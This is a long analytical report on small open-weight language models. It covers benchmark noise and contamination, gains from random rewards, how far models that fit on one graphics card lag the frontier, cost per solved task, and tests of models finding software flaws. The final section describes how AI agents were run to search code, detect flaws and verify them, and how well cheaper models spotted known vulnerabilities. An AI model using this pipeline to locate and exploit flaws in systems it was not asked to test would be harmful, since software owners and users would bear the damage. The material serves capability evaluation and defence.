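Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gives MiniCPM5-2B a score of 15 on an index that combines many kinds of test. This is the highest score for any open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the next best is 11. However, MiniCPM5-2B trails Limite by 16 points on the 2026 HMMT.

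### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Weibo and Paradigma report no agent tests for VibeThinker-3B or Limite. According to Raschka, VibeThinker's documentation states that Weibo did not train it to call tools or to program as an agent. Its contest scores are therefore poor evidence of how well it would do either.

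MiniCPM5-2B better shows what is possible at this size. In OpenBMB's published comparison, it won all three tests of tool use, all three of search and all four of general agent work, but only one of three for coding agents, according to eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests*. eWeek also advises caution about its general knowledge and its work with long documents. The blog Build Fast with AI lists a score of 97.1 on the telecom part of tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service for a phone company, but notes that larger models still do better on some of the harder, longer tests.

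This pattern makes sense if tools can supply missing knowledge but can't stop errors from accumulating. A customer-service task has few steps and clear rules, whereas a change to a large program can fail because of one wrong early assumption. However, most of the results come from the developer, and a count of wins doesn't show how large the differences were.

### Does knowledge need more parameters than reasoning?

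VibeThinker's benchmark results fit the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis of Xu and colleagues, under which reasoning needs few parameters while broad knowledge needs many. If they are right, better training should let small models catch up with larger ones on reasoning but not on broad knowledge.

Qwen3.5-4B counts against the simplest version of this idea. It has only about one billion more parameters than VibeThinker, but it scores 76.2% on GPQA Diamond in the same comparison, which halves the gap to DeepSeek V3.2. Gemma-4-12B scores 78.8%, within 4 points of DeepSeek V3.2, which is more than 50 times its size. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the 6-point difference between Qwen3.5-4B and VibeThinker could be partly chance.

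Training can also make a large difference to this score among models of the same size. SmolLM3, another 3-billion-parameter model, scores 41.7%, nearly 29 points below VibeThinker. Much of what GPQA Diamond measures must therefore be reasoning, or knowledge that a model of this size can hold. VibeThinker also started from a model specialised in programming, so its weakness in science may be due more to its training text than to its capacity.

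Simple factual questions are a cleaner test because they require less reasoning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models of the same size, measuring accuracy only on questions that both kinds of model attempted.

| Model family | Ordinary assistant | Reasoning model |
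|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion parameters | 27.5% | 34.6% |

DeepSeek made the two Qwen reasoning models here by distillation. Accuracy rises with size, and distillation did not raise it for either model, as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison between sizes is rough because each model family answered a different set of questions. DeepSeek's largest model did improve with reasoning training, perhaps because it had more partly learned facts to work from.

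Distillation did change how often the models answered. The 14-billion-parameter assistant left 1,136 questions unanswered, and the reasoning student left 102. A small reasoning model may thus be more likely to guess when it lacks a fact, and a user could easily mistake the guess for knowledge.

Research on storage suggests that small models can hold more knowledge than the hypothesis might imply. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model could hold 0.75 GB of knowledge, and a 671-billion-parameter model about 168 GB.

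By this estimate, a small model has space for a lot of textbook science, but far less than it would need for everything on the web. Each fact would also have to appear often in training, and rare facts appear only a few times in ordinary training text. So size probably matters most for obscure knowledge, and training text may matter more for a subject's common facts.

Difficulty could also explain some of these gaps, since small models may fall behind on harder problems whether or not those problems need many facts. OJBench has answers that a program can check, so VibeThinker should do well on it if the hypothesis is right. But VibeThinker trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 10 points on OJBench, almost as much as on GPQA Diamond. The hypothesis is plausible for obscure facts, but the GPQA comparison alone is weak support for it.

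### Choosing an answer by checking claims

Xu and colleagues raise VibeThinker's score on AIME 2026 from 94.3% to 97.1% by spending more test-time compute. Their method, Claim-Level Reliability Assessment, begins with 32 attempts at each problem. From each attempt, the model extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends. It then tries to disprove each claim and either upholds or rejects it. Each attempt gets a reliability score:

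reliability = (claims upheld ÷ 5)⁵

The fifth power punishes a single rejected claim heavily.

| Claims upheld | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.33 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.08 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.01 |

The method adds up the reliability of all attempts that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three attempts give the answer 204, each with four of five claims upheld and a reliability of 0.328, and one attempt gives 117 with all five upheld and a reliability of 1.00. The method picks 117, because the total for 204 is only 0.98. One more attempt that gave 204 with four claims upheld would raise that total to 1.31 and reverse the result.

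Short claims take less compute to check than whole solutions, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. But the model checks its own claims, so the method can fail when the model repeats an error from the solution during checking.

The gains are consistent with that worry. Claim checking removed 57% of VibeThinker's errors on HMMT 2025 and 49% on AIME 2026, but only 18% on IMO-AnswerBench and 9% on GPQA Diamond, where the score rose from 70.2% to 72.9%. A model can't check a claim against a fact it lacks. The method also needs some correct attempts to choose from, and the model produces fewer of them on harder problems.

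Raschka recommends keeping the 97.1% separate from ordinary pass@1 scores. A 3-billion-parameter model making 32 attempts does about as much computation as a dense 96-billion-parameter model making one attempt of the same length, and checking claims adds more. Xu and colleagues also give no score for simply choosing the most common of the 32 answers. Choosing the most common answer added 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME, so claim checking may account for only part of the improvement.

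### How far chance and settings move a score

An AIME score depends on which 30 problems the organisers happened to set. A standard estimate of the 95% margin for a score p on n problems is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 94.3% on 30 problems, this gives a margin of 8.3 points. No score can exceed 100%, so most of the uncertainty lies below 94.3%. This is the largest margin that the choice of problems would produce, and it applies if a model solves each problem either always or never. When two models take the same exam, the choice of problems affects both scores in some of the same ways, so a comparison between them is somewhat more precise than their separate scores.

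Running the model many times doesn't remove this uncertainty. Prignano and colleagues report standard errors of about half a point for Limite and VibeThinker-3B on AIME 2026, but these errors only measure how much the average would vary if the models repeated the same 30 problems.

A single run is even less reliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices of tokens. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points. One extra correct answer on the AIME adds 3.3 points, so a lucky run can make a model look better than it is. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs, and both Weibo and Paradigma use more than ten.

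Scores also depend on how the test is run. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computer moved them by up to 8. When they retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models under common conditions, the gains developers had reported from reinforcement learning fell within the variation in the starting model's own scores.

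Tu and colleagues found similar problems when they averaged 32 attempts under matched conditions. Open-RS3-1.5B's score on the 2024 AIME fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%. Its developers had trained it from DeepSeek's smallest student, which scores 29%, so the gain from their training was about 2 points rather than 18. Other models' scores barely changed, and some rose. The errors seem to come more from careless measurement than from a consistent attempt to inflate scores.

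A limit on answer length can make a model look less capable than it is. In an exchange about another of its models, MiniCPM5-1B, OpenBMB blames a disputed AIME score mainly on such a limit. The model's median answer on AIME 2026 is about 32,000 tokens, and one in ten answers is longer than 61,000. A limit of 32,768 tokens, which was usual in the 2025 research that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, would cut off nearly half the answers.

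Even well-known models have different scores in different published tables. Xu and colleagues list Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 81.9% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists it at 68.9%. For gpt-oss-20b, Xu and colleagues list 71.5% and Epoch AI lists 62.0%. Several other models have the same score in both tables, so stricter grading throughout one table can't explain the differences. The gpt-oss-20b gap could come from different reasoning settings.

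The choice of table affects the argument about size because the tables give different scores for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A score of 81.9% would put it nearly level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has many times more parameters, while 68.9% would put it slightly below VibeThinker-3B. The 13-point difference between these scores is larger than the gap between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 on the same test.

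### Test questions in the training data

Contamination could affect VibeThinker because the model comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, other members of which have memorised older tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorisation by giving models only the first 60% of each question and asking them to continue. The questions came from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, and LiveMathBench, a newer set.

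| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question exactly | Llama3.1-8B completes the question exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first part of each question. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2% correctly. In one example, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", wrote the rest of the question word for word, and solved it correctly.

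Nobody could work out the missing text from the opening, so the model must have seen these questions in training. A general ability to complete text wouldn't explain the result, because it would also help on new tests. Tu and colleagues found the same contrast in the newer Qwen3-14B-Base. Given 80% of each question, it answered 58.2% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. On non-mathematical questions, Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama.

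Some of the training results for small models therefore deserve less weight. VibeThinker-1.5B and DeepSeek's smallest distilled model were both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and their developers reported scores on the 2024 AIME. Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but a larger model in the same series had clearly memorised part of the exam. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, recommends comparing results on older and newer tests and repeating experiments on models outside the Qwen family.

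Contamination doesn't always change a score much. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper by the developers of a compact model, searched the model's training data for exact and reworded copies of test questions, removed the affected questions and scored the model again. Most results changed by less than 2.5 points, and some improved. This is reassuring about that one model, though how reassuring depends on how many of the copies the search found.

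### Gains from random rewards

Old tests can be misleading. In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

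Wu and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to contamination. They argue that random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. They tested this with automatically generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as a chain of ten operations on random numbers. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

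Part of the original gain also came from formatting. The untrained Qwen model did worse on MATH-500 when testers wrapped each question in the standard chat format, which it had not learned to use. Much of the training gain only restored the score the model already got without that format.

A competing explanation is clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. The limit affects common and rare tokens differently, so even random rewards might reinforce a model's existing habits. One of Qwen's habits is reasoning in a style that resembles code, which works well on mathematics.

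*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. The paper notes that its training problems are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence against Wu and colleagues, whose finding that the model had memorised test questions does not depend on which problems were used in later training.

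The stronger objection is that random rewards sometimes help models from other families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction apparently prompted useful behaviour that some of the random updates reinforced. Memorised questions can't explain this, because the training inputs contained no questions.

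Both mechanisms may be at work, in proportions that differ between models. Whatever the mix, a large rise in score on an old test doesn't show that a model has learned to reason, since it may only have become better at using what it had already learned. To find out whether it learned anything from the rewards, researchers need a comparison with random rewards and a test newer than the model.

### Fresh problems

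AIME 2026 is a much safer test of VibeThinker-3B than MATH-500 because the base model, one of the Qwen2.5-Coder models Alibaba released in 2024, can't have been trained on the exam. Weibo's later training could still have included the problems, since it used unnamed teacher models and finished after the exam. Weibo removed training examples that shared sequences of words with test questions, but this method can miss reworded copies. Limite was trained on VibeThinker's solutions, so any leak could have affected it too.

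Comparing a model's scores on the 2025 and 2026 exams gives a rough check of whether it trained on the newer one. Prignano and colleagues list four models from November 2025, which can't have trained on the 2026 exam because they came out before it. Their scores changed by between −3 and +5 points from the 2025 exam to the 2026 exam. VibeThinker-3B gained 2 points and Limite gained 4, both within that range, so this check gives no sign that either model trained on the 2026 exam.

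The best evidence of VibeThinker's ability comes from programming contests on the website LeetCode. Xu and colleagues tested the model on eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, the last about two weeks before their paper appeared. Each contest had four problems, and the model tried each one four times in Python. Of the 128 programs, 123 (96.1%) passed LeetCode's hidden tests.

| Model | Programs accepted |
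|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 128 of 128 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127 of 128 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 123 of 128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 of 128 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 of 128 |
| GLM-5 | 98 of 128 |

These contests are too recent for the base model to have seen, and Weibo had little time to train on them by accident. A model that could only repeat memorised solutions would not pass 96% of the tests, so the result strongly suggests that VibeThinker can solve new problems of this type, although many contest problems are variations on familiar algorithms.

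The 128 programs cover only 32 problems, so the effective sample is smaller than 128. Four of VibeThinker's five failures came in a single contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 attempts. Probably all eight models failed the same hard problem. With 32 problems, the 95% margin is up to about 7 points, which is larger than the difference between VibeThinker and GPT-5.2.

VibeThinker's 9-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is on a narrow test. LeetCode problems are short and come with a complete description and a clear test of success. Real programming often involves working out what the task is, reading thousands of lines of other people's code and recovering from mistakes over several hours. The contests don't test these skills, and Weibo didn't train VibeThinker for them. Epoch AI also cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to particular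 benchmarks. Using new contest problems doesn't rule this out if they closely resemble the training problems.

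## How soon frontier performance reaches a single graphics card

The best models that fit on one gaming card match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to benchmark data that ends in August 2025. A newer measurement suggests a lag of about ten months. The practical lag is probably longer, because open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones. The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, but a small model that reasons at length can still cost more per solved problem than a large one.

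### The lag for one gaming card

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Epoch first worked out how large a model the card can hold:

memory needed = weights + working memory + overhead

The estimate assumed 4-bit storage, which in practice takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter. It also allowed 6.6 GiB of working memory for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software. That leaves about 21 GiB of the card's 29.8 GiB for the weights, enough for roughly 40 billion parameters. The limit for the older RTX 4090 was 28 billion.

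Epoch then fitted one straight line to the top scores over time of models that fit on a single graphics card, and another to those of frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
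| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

The first three results overlap because the index includes the other two tests. The lag is longest where people judge the answers, although models that fit on a single card were also catching up there, improving by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

Epoch's data also show the lag for a single model. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, came out on 15 July 2025 and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. The first frontier model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75% and came out on 5 December 2024, 222 days (7.3 months) earlier. The lag can be measured this way only for scores that a card-sized model has already matched. OpenAI's o3 reached 83% in April 2025, and no card-sized model in the data had matched it by August.

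The estimate understates how much memory reasoning models can need. They can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which Epoch says would increase the working memory to 15 GiB. By the same formula, that leaves space for only about 25 billion parameters, so EXAONE 4.0 32B would not fit unless the user compressed the working memory. Epoch also took its scores from published tests and did not rerun the models at 4 bits, so people at home may get somewhat worse results. But they can run larger models if they accept lower quality from rounding the weights further, or lower speed from moving some weights to the computer's ordinary memory.

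### The lag for open-weight models of any size

Epoch also measures how far open-weight models of any size trail closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This lag is shorter, but many of the leading open-weight models have to run on a data-centre server.

This comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 from June 2023 scores 122, and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

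Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and 8 points between 1 January and 28 May 2026 (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months and 7 points.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the current best open-weight one. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

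Benchmark scores may also be a poor measure of how useful a model is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received. But they think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

### Newer evidence on card-sized models

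The Epoch Capabilities Index includes a more recent model of about the right size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. It is the hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The total is slightly above this report's limit for "small" but within Epoch's limit for an RTX 5090. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 in February 2026, still below the 147.3 that o3 scored in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months.

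That estimate is very uncertain. Qwen 3.5 Flash's score could plausibly be between 141 and 151, so even if the other models' scores were exact, the lag could be anything from about three months to more than a year. The estimate is not clear evidence that models small enough for a single graphics card are catching up faster than they were in 2025.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, about four times as much as an RTX 5090 has. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score among models that fit rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but the index combines test scores, so a model that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as capable.

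*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model as capable as GLM 5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. This is one company founder's opinion, and it implies notably slower progress than Epoch's trend. If GLM 5.2 trailed the closed frontier by the usual four months, the forecast implies that closed-frontier performance takes nearly two years to reach a single card.

### Why the practical lag may be longer

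Tuning to well-known benchmarks may make small models look closer to the frontier than they are on other tasks. One way to check is to compare scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on.

*How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the coding benchmark WeirdML, makes this comparison with nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

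In the most recent results, open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If the ratio of private to public lag were the same for models that fit on a single card, their 7.4-month lag on GPQA Diamond would correspond to about 13 months on a private test. The private lag could be even longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to public benchmarks.

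The private results may exaggerate the lag, however. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through hosting companies other than the developer. Faulty software at these companies can make a model perform slightly worse, and testers may not notice. Some private tests are also less secret from the developers of closed models. OpenAI, for instance, has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark it funded. Faulty hosting and access to test questions could explain some of the lag, but nobody has measured how much.

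The lag is also longer when measured from unreleased models. Leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true frontier may be ahead of the public one. This could give companies and governments more warning, because a developer can discover a dangerous ability before the model is public.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That seems too confident, because the benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, and the lag may differ for long tasks and for specific dangerous skills such as hacking, for which the UK AI Security Institute has its own estimate. A year or somewhat more is a more reasonable guess for general ability on one card.

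### Falling prices

People who don't own a suitable card can pay a company to run a model for them. According to Epoch's review, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

The underlying study by Epoch AI found much faster price declines, between 9-fold and 900-fold per year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 53% and cost $0.12, about 300 times less. Epoch estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on this test fell 40-fold per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

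*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found slower declines, partly because it measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is higher for models that write long answers, even if they are cheap per token. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and late 2025. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7 for the lowest.

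Cheaper hardware and competition explain part of this. To isolate technical progress in the models and their software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold per year.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates from 2020 to 2026 data that the list price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years. These declines are slower than the others, but they probably understate the improvement in value, because the models in each price tier also get better. A shortage of computing power could slow further declines. Epoch's researchers estimate that the world's capacity to supply tokens grows three- to fourfold per year, while demand grows about tenfold.

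### The densing law

Small models can catch up only if developers fit more ability into each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024):

capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to reach the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The "densing law" is the finding that the density of the best open-weight models doubles about every three months. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls 16-fold in a year.

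Some of Epoch's data fit this pace. In January 2025, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored 61% and 74% with a quarter of the parameters. But the decline in required size is slower when measured from Phi-4, which had already scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024 with 14 billion parameters. From that starting point, the required size fell by less than half in over five months.

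The law's measure of density depends on benchmark scores, which tuning and contamination can inflate. This measure also ignores how much a model writes, so a small model gets full credit for matching a larger one even if it uses ten times as many tokens. This may be one reason why Gundlach and colleagues found only a threefold gain in cost per year.

The trend also can't continue for long. At this pace, 125 million parameters would be enough in two years for what now takes 32 billion, but Meta's 140-million-parameter reasoning model scored 4.8% on the MATH benchmark. The amount of knowledge a model can store probably sets a firmer limit, since Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it is about 2 bits per parameter. The law summarizes recent progress on benchmarks well, but it is a poor basis for predicting when a particular ability will fit on a phone.

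### The cost of a solved task

A low price per token can be misleading if the model needs many tokens or often fails. A better measure is

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, if someone can recognise a correct answer and each attempt has the same chance of success. The numbers in this example are invented.

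| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| Tokens per attempt | 60,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.012 | $0.016 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per solved task | $0.024 | $0.020 |

The small model's tokens are 20 times cheaper, but each solved task costs 20% more.

Real models can show the same reversal. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and output length on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science, and later added models from 2026. The prices and costs per solved problem below are calculated from its figures and cover only the tokens each model wrote.

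| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per problem | Solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.40 | 3,776 | 41.5% | $0.004 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | $15.00 | 3,177 | 82.0% | $0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.15 | 116,222 | 21.5% | $0.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.20 | 55,329 | 52.0% | $0.34 |

Qwen3.5-9B costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-5.4, but about 40% more per solved problem. Gemma 4 31B, another small model, costs far less per solved problem than GPT-5.4, but partly because of which problems it solves. Further attempts may never solve the harder ones.

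The test probably exaggerates the problem. Du and colleagues chose questions on which the length of models' answers varied widely, and they made each model always pick its most likely next token, which can cause a reasoning model to get stuck repeating itself. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 9% of their mathematics problems and averaged 200,000 tokens per problem, yet it scored 90% on AIME 2026 in Paradigma's tests. Harder problems may explain some of that difference, but the model probably often got stuck too.

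Reversals also occur at ordinary commercial prices. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 22% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. The revised version covers 12 sets of tasks and puts the share at 32%. On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the right answer. GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens, which cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million, while Gemini generated 12,335, which cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

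Small models can also cost more than their list prices suggest, even on simpler work. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of choosing models for tasks that use tools, found that Qwen3.5-9B cost 29% more per request than GPT-5-nano despite its lower list price. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs that use it.

Better training can reduce the waste. Du and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model with a penalty for long answers that was stricter on easy problems. Its average answer shrank from 41,415 to 23,671 tokens and its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%, so it used almost 50% fewer tokens per solved problem.

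For people who run a model on their own card, the main drawback of a long answer is the wait. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a 55,000-token answer takes about 18 minutes. A card drawing 600 watts would use about 0.18 kilowatt-hours in that time, which costs a few cents. Long reasoning may therefore make a small model a poor choice for a busy company, but it would do little to stop a patient attacker who already owns the card.

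## Tests of finding software flaws

Small models can often recognise a flaw in a program when given the right piece of code. They are much worse at recognising that code is safe, so a scan of a whole program can return thousands of false alarms along with a few real flaws. Extra rounds of checking considerably reduce the number of results. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute in April 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Two security companies tested other models on the same two flaws and reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because one company gave the models far more help.

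### The stages of the work

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do things it shouldn't. Searching means choosing which parts of a program to examine, and detecting means recognising a flaw in the chosen code. Verifying means checking that a suspected flaw is real and serious, and exploiting means building a working attack that uses it. A defender can repair a flaw after verifying it, but an attacker must also exploit it.

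Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used the model to look for flaws. The model first rated each of a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the most likely. Each copy could read the code, guess at a flaw, and run the program to test the guess. A further copy filtered out trivial findings, and human experts checked the most serious ones before Anthropic reported them.

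A thousand of these runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

### Detecting a flaw in isolated code

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, replied within days that much of this ability was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested cheaper models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. He cut out the functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) containing the flaws and showed them to the models.

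One flaw was in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flawed function copied network data into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit, a common mistake. Fort also told the models that the data came from the network. All eight models detected the flaw in a single attempt, including gpt-oss-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. The system compares numbers that wrap around to the start after reaching a maximum, and for some values, two comparisons that should contradict each other are both true. Fort's prompt hinted at this by asking the models to consider wraparound. He graded their answers from A to F. The last column below comes from a later test in which he showed the models the repaired FreeBSD function.

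| Model | Fits on one consumer card | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD function judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | Found | A+ | 3 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | No | Found | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | Found | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Found | B− | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Found | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Size not given | Found | D | 1 of 3 |
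| Qwen3 32B | Yes | Found | F | 2 of 3 |

Fort stresses that gpt-oss-120b, which explained the whole OpenBSD flaw, has only 5.1 billion active parameters. But it has 117 billion in total, so it needs about 60 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. None of the models that fit on a consumer graphics card fully explained the flaw. Gemma 4 31B identified how the system would crash but not the faulty comparison that makes the crash possible, and Qwen3 32B's answer described the code as "robust to such scenarios".

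The test is good evidence that small models can detect a familiar type of mistake in a short piece of code. It is weak evidence about subtle flaws, since each model had one attempt at one example. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on how well the models would do in a search without hints.

### Repaired code

A reader, Chase Brower, found a more basic problem when he showed gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. If a model calls code unsafe whether or not it is, its success on the flawed version means very little, since a program that answered "unsafe" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight.

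Fort then ran six models three times on each version of the function. All 18 runs on the original version found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version also reported a flaw. The usual argument in those 12 runs was that the length of the data could be negative and so pass the new check. FreeBSD stores that length in a form that can't be negative, so the argument is wrong.

However, whether a model raises false alarms can depend on the code it is given. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks unsafe but discards the dangerous input before using it. gpt-oss-20b analyzed the program correctly, while gpt-oss-120b and most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models he tried did not. The program comes from a well-known public benchmark, so some models may have seen it in training. One example is also too little evidence to conclude that small models are generally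 better at this.

### What false alarms do to a scan

Flaws are rare, so even a modest rate of false alarms can overwhelm the real findings. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which are flawed. A model flags all 10, and it flags sound functions as often as Fort's six models flagged the repaired one:

false alarms = 9,990 × 12/18 = 6,660

total flags = 6,660 + 10 = 6,670

share of flags that are real = 10 ÷ 6,670 = 0.15%

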